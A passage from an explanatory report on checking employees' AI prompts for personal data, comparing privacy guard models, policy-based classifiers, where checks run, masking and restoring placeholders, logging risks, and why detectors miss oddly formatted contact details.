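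Solving for the number caught gives

caught = errors × F1 ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)) = 71 × 0.7473 ÷ (2 × 0.2527) = 105

Protect therefore missed 16 of the 121 violations, and the other 55 errors were false alarms. The same calculation works for the other models.

| Guard | Violations caught (of 121) | Harmless texts flagged (of 374) | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 105 | 55 | 0.747 | 85.7% |
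| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 25 | 0.661 | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3n, no adapter | 87 | 59 | 0.652 | 81.2% |
| WildGuard | 90 | 101 | 0.577 | 73.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66 | 53 | 0.550 | 78.2% |
| A guard that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75.6% |

The last row shows why accuracy is an unreliable measure. WildGuard, an open guard for general harm, caught 90 violations but also flagged 101 harmless texts, so its accuracy was lower than that of a guard that flags nothing.

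Protect and GPT-4.1 differ less in skill than their F1 scores suggest. Protect made 71 errors and GPT-4.1 made 74. Protect caught 33 more violations but raised 30 more false alarms, as a guard with a lower threshold would. A company worried about leaks would prefer Protect's balance, but GPT-4.1 might have come close to it if instructed to flag more.

The adapter's effect is clearest in the comparison with plain Gemma. Gemma with the adapter caught 18 more violations and raised 4 fewer false alarms, so both recall and precision improved.

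### Limits of the Protect test

FutureAGI built Protect, the test and the labels. Gemini reviewed 48,218 texts, which equals the number of training and test texts combined, so the test labels went through the same revision as the training labels. The test therefore largely measures how closely each guard's output matches Gemini's labels. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison for this reason, but Protect has a milder form of the same advantage because it is the only guard in the table trained on Gemini's labels.

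They also chose the best of the four formats using the test set. With the verdict-only format, Protect's lead over GPT-4.1 would have been 0.032 instead of 0.087. Protect caught 87% of the violations, but there were only 121, so the true rate for similar texts could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 92%.

The other guards use different definitions. Llama Guard's privacy category covers only information that could undermine someone's security, so some of its 55 misses may be correct under its own rules. WildGuard covers 13 kinds of risk, so it may have flagged some of the 101 harmless texts for reasons unrelated to privacy.

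The biggest problem for the clerk's employer is the kind of text in the test. One of the two privacy texts that Avinash and colleagues print explains that Walter White, a television character, has no real bank account number. The other begins by offering "the private medical information you requested" and describes an athlete from the 1924 Olympics. Both look like a chatbot's answers. A test made of such texts is a poor guide to how Protect would treat a payment reminder, a pasted email thread or a CV. Violations also made up 24% of the test, probably a much larger share than in ordinary office prompts.

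### Guards that follow a company's own policy

FutureAGI would have to relabel examples and train a new adapter to change what Protect flags. Other guards take the written policy of the company using them as part of their instructions, so that company can change a rule by editing a sentence.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested in *DynaGuard* whether guards trained on a fixed list can do this too. They wrote 543 test dialogues with policies such as "Do not share internal company policies", and added a category for policy breaches to the fixed-list guards. Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 0.131 and WildGuard 0.209, while their 8-billion-parameter guard, DynaGuard, which they trained on 40,000 policies, reached 0.731. Adding "supplier's bank account" to the categories in a fixed-list guard's template is therefore unlikely to work.

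A policy can catch leaks that a list of data types misses, as one of their dialogues shows. A gym's chatbot must not reveal when its members train. A user asks for appointments before noon if a certain member has a session on 15 August, and after noon otherwise. The chatbot offers two morning appointments, which reveals that the member has a session that day. A span detector would find nothing to mark because the answer contains none of the member's details.

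DynaGuard judges a chatbot's answers, so a company would have to adapt it to check employees' prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, can check prompts without being adapted. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that can classify user messages under any policy the developer supplies. A company can run them on its own servers, so it does not have to send prompts to another provider for checking.

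These models reason before they answer, which takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company uses smaller classifiers to decide which texts its internal version of the guard should check. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models. Their written reasoning can also contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy, so companies should be careful about showing it to employees.

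Users can turn reasoning on or off in NVIDIA's guard. The *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* recommends turning it off for standard safety categories and on for complex or unfamiliar policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* describes a newer NVIDIA guard that also accepts images and custom policies. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, part of the research behind this approach, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) found that guards trained to reason needed far fewer examples to reach competitive results. That would help a company with only a few hundred labelled prompts.

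*AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard to reason only when it is worth the time. The guard has 4 billion parameters and scored 88.2 on a test with changing policies, just behind the 88.8 of a much larger general model. One of the two models trained this way learned to reason on roughly 43% of policies. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict for about 23% of policies but spoiled a correct one for about 18%, a net gain of about 5 percentage points. This small gain makes Protect's poor results with reasoning less surprising.

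### A contact-data policy for the clerk

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. It advises against words like "usually" and asks for a clear order of priority, with a route to human review for ambiguous cases. A short policy for the clerk's employer might look like this:

> INSTRUCTIONS: Classify the employee's prompt. Return 0 (send), 1 (stop) or 2 (ask a person), followed by the numbers of the rules that apply.
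>
> DEFINITIONS: Contact data are details used to reach or pay someone, such as a phone number, email address, postal address or bank account number. A private customer buys from us for personal use. A business contact deals with us on behalf of an organisation.
>
> STOP
> 1.1: Contact data of a private customer.
> 1.2: A named private customer's debt, illness or complaint, even without contact data.
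> 1.3: Any individual's own bank account number.
>
> SEND
> 0.1: Work contact data of a business contact.
> 0.2: Our own account, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32.
> 0.3: Prompts that no other rule covers.
>
> ASK
> 2.1: Contact data of a named person, if the prompt does not show whether they are a private customer or a business contact.
>
> PRIORITY: 1 overrides 2, and 2 overrides 0.
>
> EXAMPLES: "Thank Tom Baker, the buyer at Hill Ltd, at tom.baker@example.com." Answer: 0, rule 0.1.
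> "Tom Baker still owes us for the sofa in his flat." Answer: 1, rule 1.2.

The company has room to add a few more examples, since OpenAI suggests four to six and found in early tests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best. The next table applies the rules to different versions of the clerk's prompt and compares them with Cloudflare's list of data types. It shows the answers the policy requires, which a model may not always give.

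| What the prompt contains | Answer under the policy | Types on Cloudflare's list |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's original wording | Ask (2.1) | Name, email, phone, bank account |
| The original, with "in accounts payable at Hill Ltd" after Shah's name | Send (0.1, 0.2) | Name, email, phone, bank account |
| The original, with "for the sofa in her flat" after the order number | Stop (1.1, 1.2) | Name, email, phone, bank account |
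| Only Shah's name and the unpaid bill for the sofa in her flat | Stop (1.2) | Name |
| A refund of travel costs to the personal account of Shah, who works at Hill Ltd | Stop (1.3) | Name, bank account |

Cloudflare's list gives the same result for the first three prompts, although the policy treats each differently. The difference depends on a few words about a job or a sofa, which a detector that looks only for types of data cannot use. The policy also covers the debt, which none of the data-type lists includes. The supplier's IBAN no longer causes a false alarm, because the policy identifies it as the company's own.

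The clerk's original prompt doesn't show who Shah is, so the guard can only refer it to a person. If employees seldom mention whether a customer is a private individual, someone will have to review a lot of reminders. The company could reduce the number by looking customers up in its records and adding the result to the guard's instructions.

A policy can also distinguish between supplying data and asking for it, which the PII/Privacy label in Aegis 2.0 does not do. OpenAI's example spam policy gives each text two labels, one for whether it contains spam and one for whether it asks for spam to be written. A contact-data policy could do the same.

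### How reliably guards follow a policy

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafePyramid* on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with policies written for it. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. A model's answer counts as an exact match only if it lists every rule that the conversation violates and no others.

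Some models received the whole policy at once. In a second version of the test, the researchers asked about one rule at a time, included any other rules that affected it, and combined the answers. The table shows the share of exact matches.

| Model | Independent rules, whole policy | Independent rules, one at a time | With exceptions, whole policy | With exceptions, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
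| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.8% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 46.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 37.5% | 2.3% | 28.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | not tested | 6.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

The models judge individual rules better than these percentages suggest, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 52% of cases. OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-safeguard also gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time.

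The clerk's employer has an easier task. Its policy has seven rules, and the prompts are often shorter than Zhang and colleagues' conversations, which average about 13 turns. Citing the wrong rule also does no harm if the decision to send or stop the prompt is right. The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is more worrying, because contact-data policies tend to have many exceptions. Phone numbers are forbidden except for business contacts, and account numbers except for the company's own.

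Most of that drop disappears when the guard checks the prompt against one rule at a time, so the guard seems to apply individual rules well enough but fails to handle how they interact. A company could run a separate check for each rule and include that rule's exceptions in the check. Seven rules would then take seven calls to the guard, although the company could run them at the same time.

When rules were independent, a common error among the general models was to match a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. When rules had exceptions, the models often applied one because of a single phrase and overlooked details that ruled it out. A guard might similarly see "accounts payable" in an email signature and let through a private customer's phone number in the same thread. The company should include prompts like that in its own tests.

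Language models wrote the conversations and policies in SafePyramid and chose the labels by majority vote. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do the same task, but an employee applying 29 interacting rules to a long conversation would presumably make mistakes too.

### Finding the characters to remove

When the guard stops a prompt under rule 1.1, the company knows that the prompt contains a private customer's contact data but not where. The verdict is the same whether the prompt contains one phone number or a spreadsheet of 200.

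To find the text to mask, the company could ask gpt-oss-safeguard to quote it, since the model can return a short rationale along with its verdict. But the model generates the quotation token by token and may change a digit or stop after the first few items in a long list. Software could catch a changed digit by checking that each quotation appears in the prompt, but this check would not detect items the model left out.

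A span detector can find the positions, and the software can use the rule number to help decide which types of data to mask. Under rule 1.1, for example, it could mask email addresses and phone numbers but leave the supplier's IBAN. This works for the clerk's reminder because it names only one person. If an email thread includes both a private customer and a buyer at Hill Ltd, the verdict does not show which phone number belongs to the customer, so the software has to mask both or risk leaving the customer's number visible.

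## Where the check runs and what it does with a detection

A guard can inspect only the text that passes through the place where it runs. If the clerk pastes the payment reminder into ChatGPT, the text goes from the clipboard to the browser and then over the company's network to OpenAI. If the clerk uses an application the supplier built, the text goes to that application first. The application may add customer records to the prompt before sending it to a model. It often sends the prompt through a gateway, a program that forwards prompts from all the company's applications.

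| Where the check runs | What it can inspect | What it never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Pastes and uploads on computers the company manages | Employees' own phones and computers |
| Browser | Text and files sent to the websites on its list | Other browsers, desktop programs and unlisted sites |
| Network | Web traffic from browsers, desktop programs and add-ins | Traffic that bypasses the company's network, such as a phone on mobile data |
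| In front of an application | Prompts arriving at the company's own application | Records the application adds afterwards, and public chatbots |
| Company gateway | Prompts as the applications send them, including added records | Text that employees enter on public chatbot sites |
| Model provider | Prompts sent through the company's account | Personal accounts and, in some services, data going to and from tools |

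### Devices, browsers and networks

Microsoft Purview's device check classifies the clipboard's contents when an employee pastes them, so it doesn't cover a phone number typed by hand. It works in Edge, Chrome, Firefox and, on Macs, Safari, but Chrome and Firefox on Windows require an extension.

A separate check inside the Edge browser inspects typed or pasted text before the employee submits it. For consumer AI sites, it works only on Windows computers that the company manages. Microsoft's list of supported sites has 21 entries, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek but not Claude, and a policy covers only the ones the company selects. Some sites, such as Meta AI, occasionally send encoded content to changing addresses, which can interfere with the check. A blocking policy also stops employees from opening the selected sites in unprotected browsers. On a home computer, the check covers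 only the company's own apps in the employee's work profile, so the clerk could switch to a personal profile and paste the reminder into ChatGPT.

Checks on files arrived later than checks on text. Microsoft began a public preview of file checks in late November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), about a month after Eindhoven reported its staff's uploads, many of which were documents.

A network check can also cover desktop programs and Office add-ins, which Microsoft's *Close the gaps* gives as the main reason to add one. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the company has to decrypt it first. Microsoft (2026) tells customers to confirm that they can do this before using its network inspection.

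One version of Microsoft's network check, still in preview, uses another vendor's equipment to collect the traffic and send it to Microsoft for classification. This doesn't delay the prompt, and Microsoft says the results can take 30 minutes to appear. Like Eindhoven's sample check, this version finds a disclosure after it has happened. It also gives the text to a second company. A newer version, which Microsoft announced in July 2026, evaluates the text before it reaches the outside service.

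### Gateways, applications and providers

A gateway can check prompts without sending them to another company. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* describes how to connect its gateway to Presidio, which a company can run on its own servers. Redpanda's gateway sends every prompt to Amazon for checking, even if the prompt is meant for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Amazon therefore receives the personal data that the check is meant to keep from the model provider. That may be acceptable to a supplier that already keeps its customer records with Amazon, but the supplier should know about it.

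Cloudflare's detector runs in front of an application. If the clerk types only "remind Priya Shah about her order" and the application then fetches her address and phone number, the detector checks only the typed text, which contains her name but not her contact details. The supplier would need a second check after the application adds those details to the prompt.

A check at the model provider runs later still, after the text has left the company, but it can keep personal data from the model by masking it. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* documents such a check for Amazon's Bedrock service. This check does not inspect data going to and from tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to look up a customer or send an email. If a tool returned Shah's customer record, the model would receive it unmasked.

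Approved assistants can also pass text to other services. *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot may turn part of a prompt into a query for an outside search service. When Purview detects personal data, it can block the search alone, so Copilot still answers from the company's documents.

Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports on a survey commissioned by the security vendor BlackFog of 400 IT security decision-makers at UK and US companies with more than 500 employees. Of these, 47% said their organisation had exposed sensitive data through AI tools, and 77% of that group (about 145 respondents) said an approved tool was involved.

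The survey suggests that choosing an approved provider is not enough, but it doesn't show that approved tools are riskier than others. If most employees use the approved tool, most incidents will probably involve it too. The survey also covered every kind of sensitive data, relied on what respondents knew about, and came from a company with an interest in selling controls. Fifty-six percent of respondents said that AI agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls, which fits the gap in Amazon's check.

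### From several detections to one decision

The company needs to make a single decision about the clerk's prompt, even though it may produce five detections. LiteLLM's gateway accepts a separate threshold and action for each type of data. The table shows what would happen under a policy that masks names, emails and phone numbers but blocks bank details. Most of the scores come from Presidio's rules, with the country list corrected, but the name's score is invented.

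| Detection | Score | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya Shah, as a name | 0.85 | 0.7 | Mask |
| priya.shah@example.com | 1.0 | 0.6 | Mask |
| 020 7946 0123, as a phone number | 0.4 | 0.4 | Mask |
| 2079460188, as a phone number | 0.4 | 0.4 | Mask |
| The supplier's IBAN | 1.0 | 0.7 | Block |

A general threshold of 0.7, the value in one of LiteLLM's examples, would exclude Shah's phone number. The lower threshold for phone numbers includes both it and the order number.

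If any detected item is set to "block", the gateway rejects the whole request, even if every other item is set to "mask". The supplier's own IBAN therefore stops the reminder, even though it is the only item that isn't about Shah. The supplier could put that account on an allow list or change the action for bank accounts to masking.

Rules that treat each type separately cannot respond to combinations. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system in which detectors only report what they find, and a separate policy manager chooses the action after receiving all the reports. In the paper's example, a policy allows a person's name or mildly offensive language, but blocks a sentence that contains both a name and any detected hate. For contact data, the supplier could allow a bank account number on its own but block one that appears beside a private customer's name.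 It could also change this rule for one country without retraining a detector.

The number of detections can also help determine what to do with a prompt. A company might mask the phone numbers in a prompt that has five or fewer and ask a person to review any prompt with more, since 200 numbers suggest a pasted customer list. The rule should count each number once, because an email thread may repeat the same signature ten times. It would also miss an employee who pastes the list in 40 small pieces, unless the guard keeps a running total across prompts.

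### Blocking, asking, redirecting and logging

Blocking keeps the prompt from the model, but the clerk still has to write a reminder. The error message in LiteLLM's example shows the type of data detected and the guard that blocked the prompt. The clerk then knows what type of data to remove, but may still have to search for it in a long email thread.

A guard can instead warn the clerk and ask for confirmation. Purview's paste check offers this as "Block with override", while its browser check for consumer AI sites can only allow or block. The clerk may know that Shah handles invoices for a company, information the guard lacks. But an override relies on the judgement of the hurried employee whose mistake the guard is meant to catch.

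The company can also send the prompt to a model it trusts more. Microsoft (2026) added an Edge option to open a blocked prompt in the employer's own Microsoft 365 Copilot. The prompt's text stays the same, so the clerk gets the full letter with the right name and account number. The supplier still needs a basis for sharing Shah's details with the new recipient, and the web-search gap remains.

Logging detections without intervening is useful for testing a new rule, because a company can find out how often the rule would have interrupted people before it starts blocking. During the test, the provider still receives the full prompts. Cloudflare gives an example in which one rule blocks card numbers and another only logs email addresses.

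### Masking the reminder and restoring it

Masking lets the clerk use the outside model without giving it Shah's details. Suppose the supplier has changed its bank-account rule to masking and excluded its order numbers from phone detection. The gateway replaces each detected item with a stand-in and keeps a private list of what each stand-in means. The model receives:

> Write a reminder to PERSON_1 (EMAIL_1, PHONE_1) that order 2079460188 is unpaid. She can pay into IBAN_1.

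The model might return, "Dear PERSON_1, order 2079460188 is still unpaid. Please pay into IBAN_1." The gateway looks up the two stand-ins and replaces them with Priya Shah's name and the supplier's IBAN. The clerk sees a finished letter, and the provider has neither Shah's name nor her contact details. The provider still has the order number and the fact that the order is unpaid.

Numbered placeholders distinguish the people mentioned in a prompt. If an email says that Priya Shah approved an invoice and Tom Baker disputed it, replacing both names with PERSON hides who did what. With PERSON_1 and PERSON_2, the model can summarise the dispute correctly and the gateway can restore the right names. Each placeholder must refer to the same person throughout the conversation, or a follow-up question about PERSON_1 could end up referring to Baker. Langfuse's *LLM Security & Guardrails* demonstrates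 the method on a court transcript, masking the names before the text goes to OpenAI and restoring them in the summary.

The software can restore the original details only if the model copies the stand-ins exactly. If the model writes "Person 1" instead of PERSON_1, the software can't match it. Even an exact copy can give an awkward result, as when "Dear Ms PERSON_1" becomes "Dear Ms Priya Shah". Realistic stand-ins, such as made-up names, read more naturally. But if the software fails to restore one, the letter goes out addressed to somebody who doesn't exist, whereas the clerk would probably notice PERSON_1.

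The model may also react to the masking. In one of LiteLLM's examples, a user supplies a card number and an email address, and the model responds to the placeholders by advising against sharing sensitive information. WiLine's *Mask Your Logs, Not Your Prompts* argues that even numbered placeholders cause refusals, and recommends sending the model the real text and masking only the logs. WiLine promotes its own hosting for such gateways, and it presents this as a general view without giving a measured refusal rate. Its recommendation also removes the protection that matters here, because the provider receives Shah's details.

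### Tasks that need the real values

Masking works for the reminder because the model can write a polite letter without the account number. It fails when the task depends on the number itself. If the clerk asks whether GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 is a valid IBAN, the model receives "Is IBAN_1 valid?" and has no digits to test. Its reply may point this out. But if it guesses "Yes, IBAN_1 is valid", the gateway restores the number, and the clerk sees the guess as a confident answer about the real IBAN.

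A mistyped account number has the opposite problem. Presidio's IBAN rule would mask the correct number but ignores the mistyped one, which goes to the provider unmasked unless another rule catches part of it. An ordinary program can avoid both problems by running the IBAN test on the clerk's own computer.

Other office tasks also depend on the hidden values, though less obviously. The model can't group customers by area code or correct a misspelt email address if it receives only stand-ins. It also can't identify "Priya Shah" and "P. Shah" as probably the same person once the gateway has replaced these names with PERSON_1 and PERSON_2. For such tasks, a company could send the real values to a model it runs itself, and use masking for letters and summaries.

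### Measured effects on answers

*Guarding Your Conversations* (Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of masking. In the prototype, a small "gatekeeper" model on the user's computer rewrites the question without personal data and sends the new version to GPT-4o. The study used two gatekeepers, Microsoft's Phi3.5 and Google's larger Gemma2.

For the automatic test, they took 120 real health questions of different lengths and added personal details by hand. They compared each original question with its rewritten version, and GPT-4o's answer to the original with its answer to the rewrite. Software converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, where 1 is a perfect match. Both gatekeepers preserved much of the meaning, but Gemma2 preserved more than Phi3.5. The difference between them was smaller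 for the answers than for the questions, so some of the weaker rewriting seems to have had little effect on GPT-4o's answers.

The gatekeepers added a few seconds per question on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. An office laptop would probably be slower. In early tests, the gatekeepers sometimes added details the user had not asked for, so the researchers instructed them to return only the rewritten question.

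Thirty-nine students and staff then tested the prototype by asking their own health questions, three for each gatekeeper, with made-up private information added. They generally strongly agreed that the system had removed the private details and understood the question. They were slightly less positive about the waiting time.

These results are encouraging for health advice, which rarely depends on the patient's name, but they are weaker evidence for the clerk's work. Two letters that differ by one digit in an account number would get almost the same similarity score, even though one would send the money to the wrong account. The study did not check whether the answers were correct. Rewriting also removes the stand-ins that restoration needs, so the clerk would probably get a letter to "the customer" and have to add the name and account number by hand.

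An earlier experiment by Khoje, summarised by Uzor and colleagues, gives some support for using consistent stand-ins in tasks that depend on who is connected to whom. Khoje used GPT-4 to mask synthetic records of 1,000 patients and 20 doctors, always replacing the same item with the same string, and counts such as the number of patients per doctor remained highly accurate. However, real office text has more spelling variations than synthetic records.

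### A paste rule that never blocks

A guard may not take the action a company has chosen, even when the choice is sensible. In *DLP Policy*, an administrator with the username Bosanac89 (April 2026) described a Purview policy meant to stop people from pasting card numbers and similar data into AI sites. It blocked file uploads to ChatGPT, but pastes went through. Purview's activity log recorded each paste with the result "Allow" under a "JIT Fallback Allow Rule", which the administrator had not written.

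Bertram (2026), in *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites*, explains several ways this can happen. Purview has two kinds of website list, and only the "sensitive service domain group" works for pastes, so adding chatgpt.com to the other list has no effect on them. Microsoft confirms this in its instructions and tells administrators to link the paste rule to such groups.

A rule can also fail to block a paste because of the detection method it uses. According to a Microsoft troubleshooting article that Bertram quotes, the paste check does not use exact data match, trained classifiers or the detectors for names, even when the rule is configured correctly. A supplier could therefore load its customer list into Purview, write a rule to protect it and still not stop anyone from pasting Shah's details. Patterns for card numbers or IBANs can work on pastes. Microsoft lists exact data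 match among the strengths of its device checks, so a reader could easily assume that it covers pastes too.

The check also fails without warning when a licence is missing or a computer is outside the policy's scope. Companies on the cheaper E3 licence can create the rule and see it marked as applied, but it will never inspect pasted text.

None of this establishes what went wrong for Bosanac89, who reported setting up the right kind of group and using ordinary patterns. The one reply suggested that the group might not be attached to the paste action, or that copying between a Mac and a virtual Windows machine had bypassed the check. Bertram calls the case unresolved and notes that Microsoft's documentation does not explain the fallback label. Whatever the cause, before relying on the rule, an administrator should paste invented personal data into each AI site and confirm that the log shows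 "Block". The administrator should repeat the test in every browser that employees use, because a successful block in Edge doesn't show that the rule works in Chrome without its extension.

### Logs that keep the personal data

Security teams need detection logs to investigate disclosures and identify false alarms, but these logs tend to contain the prompts that the company considered sensitive.

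If a company turns on Amazon's request log, AWS stores the original prompt there even when the guard masked it for the model. The detailed report that the guard returns to the application also contains the original phone number or email address for the application to use, so an application that saves the report also saves that data.

By default, Cloudflare's data-loss-prevention service hides the detected item but keeps 75 bytes of text on each side (75 characters in plain English text), according to Cloudflare's *Logging options*. If the supplier searches only for email addresses, the log entry for the clerk's prompt would show asterisks in place of the letters in Shah's address. The text before the address would still include her name, and the text after it would include her phone number, the unpaid order and the first eight characters of the IBAN.

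Cloudflare encrypts these excerpts with a key that the customer controls. Customers can also log the whole prompt and answer, or send an unaltered copy of the request to outside storage, where Cloudflare's encryption no longer protects it. In April, Cloudflare (2026) announced an option that stores the detected item in full for investigations.

Masking the prompt in a log may not be enough either. WiLine tested LiteLLM's log-only mode by asking a model for a customer's first name and email domain. In the log, LiteLLM replaced the name and address in the question with placeholders but stored the model's answer with the customer's full name in it. Most useful answers to the clerk's request would also include the customer's name, because a payment reminder begins with it.

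A guard's log can also expose data that the guard wasn't built to detect. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fault affecting custom guards. If such a guard returned the whole request instead of just its verdict, LiteLLM could copy the request's hidden headers, including keys to paid services, into the logs. LiteLLM fixed the fault in March 2026 and told affected companies to replace any exposed keys, but a customer can't as easily replace a home address that ends up in a log.

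## Why personal data gets missed

A guard can receive a prompt and still miss the personal data in it. Much of the evidence on why this happens comes from the model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter. De Bourcy and colleagues had GPT models write test texts that each contain one difficulty, and they did not train the filter on such texts. Researchers rely on invented text because nobody has published a collection of real prompts with the personal data marked. Publishing one would disclose the data that a guard is supposed to protect (*SurrogateShield*, 2026). Tests on invented text are better at showing which difficulties matter than at predicting how much a company's guard will miss.

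### Numbers without a label

The first test measures how much the filter depends on a clue such as "number". It has 1,181 English examples with the clue before the personal data ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), 1,179 with the clue after it and 1,200 with no clue. The table gives recall.

| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
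| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

A phone number is harder to recognise by itself than an email address because it is just a string of digits. The filter can use words on both sides of a number, but a clue after the number helps much less than one before it. The figures for addresses are low even with a clue, and de Bourcy and colleagues do not explain why. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.853 for addresses on AI4Privacy, so the stress test probably contains harder addresses.

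The filter can miss phone numbers in pasted spreadsheets because most of the numbers in a column are far from the heading "Phone". If it detected them at the same rate as numbers with no nearby clue, it would miss about 136 out of 200. It would probably do better on a real column, where neighbouring cells give some hints, but the test did not include columns.

Software can reduce the problem by putting the heading back before each value, as in "Phone: 020 7946 0123", and checking that version. Rules also help, because Presidio can report unlabeled phone numbers if the company sets a low enough threshold, though this causes more false alarms. Fine-tuning the filter on the company's own tables should help too.

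A wrong label can hurt detection as much as a missing one. In another test, the text introduces a gift card number as a dice-roll sequence, or an email address as the title of a painting. Recall on 178 such examples was 0.687. The office equivalent is a customer's mobile number typed into the order reference field. A checksum would still catch a card number or IBAN in the wrong field, but phone numbers don't have one.

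### Dictated, scanned and copied text

Many of the unusual formats in De Bourcy and colleagues' adversarial tests also occur by accident. Dictation software may write digits as words, a scanned letter may have stray spaces, and text copied from a PDF often has line breaks in the wrong places. The examples here use Priya Shah's details.

| Format | Example | Texts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
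| Odd spacing | 0 20 79 4601 23 | 270 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
| Digits as words | zero two zero, seven nine four six | 156 | 0.674 | 0.715 |
| Phonetic alphabet | papa romeo india yankee alpha | 115 | 0.694 | 0.273 |
| Line breaks | priya.shah@ / example / .com | 219 | 0.812 | 0.453 |
| Look-alike characters | Pr¡ya Shah | 247 | 0.907 | 0.824 |
| "At" and "dot" in words | priya.shah [at] example [dot] com | 85 | 0.976 | 0.561 |

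Low precision can also mean that the filter found only part of an item. In one example, line breaks split a LinkedIn profile URL into five pieces. The filter marked the two pieces containing the person's name as `private_person` and left the rest of the URL in the text.

Different detectors fail on different formats. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested Presidio and a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typing errors, abbreviations or no punctuation. Presidio's recall fell from 0.893 on the tidy texts to 0.780 on the messy ones, and Qwen's fell from 0.917 to 0.787. Presidio missed email addresses with "at" and "dot" written out, and phone numbers with an extension, such as "+1-766-693-8011x84895". Qwen found every phone number and performed much better on typing errors, but it returned unusable output for 14 of the messy texts.

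Qwen also found only 54% of the card numbers in the messy texts, largely because it labelled many others as social security numbers. The study counts these as misses, but a company that masks both types would still have masked them. For such a company, the share of personal data that reached the provider would therefore be smaller than the share counted as missed.

Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running several detectors together, so that an item gets through only if all of them miss it. On the messy texts, Presidio missed 4.8% of email addresses and Qwen missed 6.2%. If these misses were independent, both would miss the same address only 0.3% of the time. They probably aren't, since an oddly written address is harder for any detector. Running both detectors also adds their false alarms together.

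An easier first step is to tidy the text before checking it. A short program can turn "zero two zero" into 020, join broken lines and remove spaces between digits. The company can also write new patterns for formats its guard has missed, or fine-tune a model on those formats. Zafar and Nowaczyk advise testing on old cases as well as new ones afterwards, because training a model on one kind of text can make it worse at handling another.

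A larger second model helps but does not remove the problem. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) masked synthetic texts with 12 tools, then had GPT-4.1 try to identify the person each text was about. When Presidio did the masking, GPT-4.1 could identify 41% of people if their details were in standard form and 77% if they were not. When GPT-4.1 also did the masking, the figures were 26% and 58%.

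### Meaning set earlier in the text

Sometimes the clue is far from the number. In one of de Bourcy and colleagues' examples, the writer says that "marigold" will stand for a home electricity account number. Much later, after unrelated conversation, the writer says, "As mentioned earlier, 'marigold' is 7281-0543-98217." The filter's recall fell as the distance between the definition and the number grew.

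The filter's design may be part of the reason, since a definition more than 1,024 tokens away cannot affect how the filter labels the number, but this link is an inference. De Bourcy and colleagues instead suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. Both may be true, in which case fine-tuning would help over short distances but not beyond the 1,024-token limit.

The same thing happens in ordinary documents. A contract may define "the Guarantor" on the first page and give that person's account number on the twelfth, or a note above a table may identify column C as patient numbers. The filter can process the whole contract, but it still classifies each number by the text around it. Rules can find the number if it has a distinctive format or a checksum. Otherwise, the company needs a second model that can use the whole document.

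### Other languages and scripts

The two main tests of Privacy Filter in other languages give very different results. De Bourcy and colleagues used synthetic texts with all types of personal data. Uppala used MultiCoNER, a public name-recognition test, and counted only people's names.

| Language | F1, all types (de Bourcy and colleagues) | F1, names only (Uppala) |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.933 | 0.07 |
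| Mandarin Chinese | 0.917 | 0.138 |
| Russian | 0.895 | not tested |
| Hindi | 0.886 | 0.268 |
| Arabic | 0.878 | not tested |
| Bengali | 0.863 | 0.198 |
| Farsi | not tested | 0.038 |
| Ukrainian | not tested | 0.027 |

Uppala concludes from tests in Farsi and Ukrainian, not Arabic and Russian, that the filter fails on Arabic and Cyrillic script. Names are also harder to find than email addresses. The biggest difference is probably the kind of text. MultiCoNER is encyclopedic, so most people in it are presumably public figures, and OpenAI designed the filter to mark only private people. Even in English, the filter found only 28% of the names.

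The Portuguese results are the clearest sign that the type of test matters more than the script. Portuguese uses the Latin alphabet and has the highest score in de Bourcy and colleagues' test, but in Uppala's test it scores little better than Farsi.

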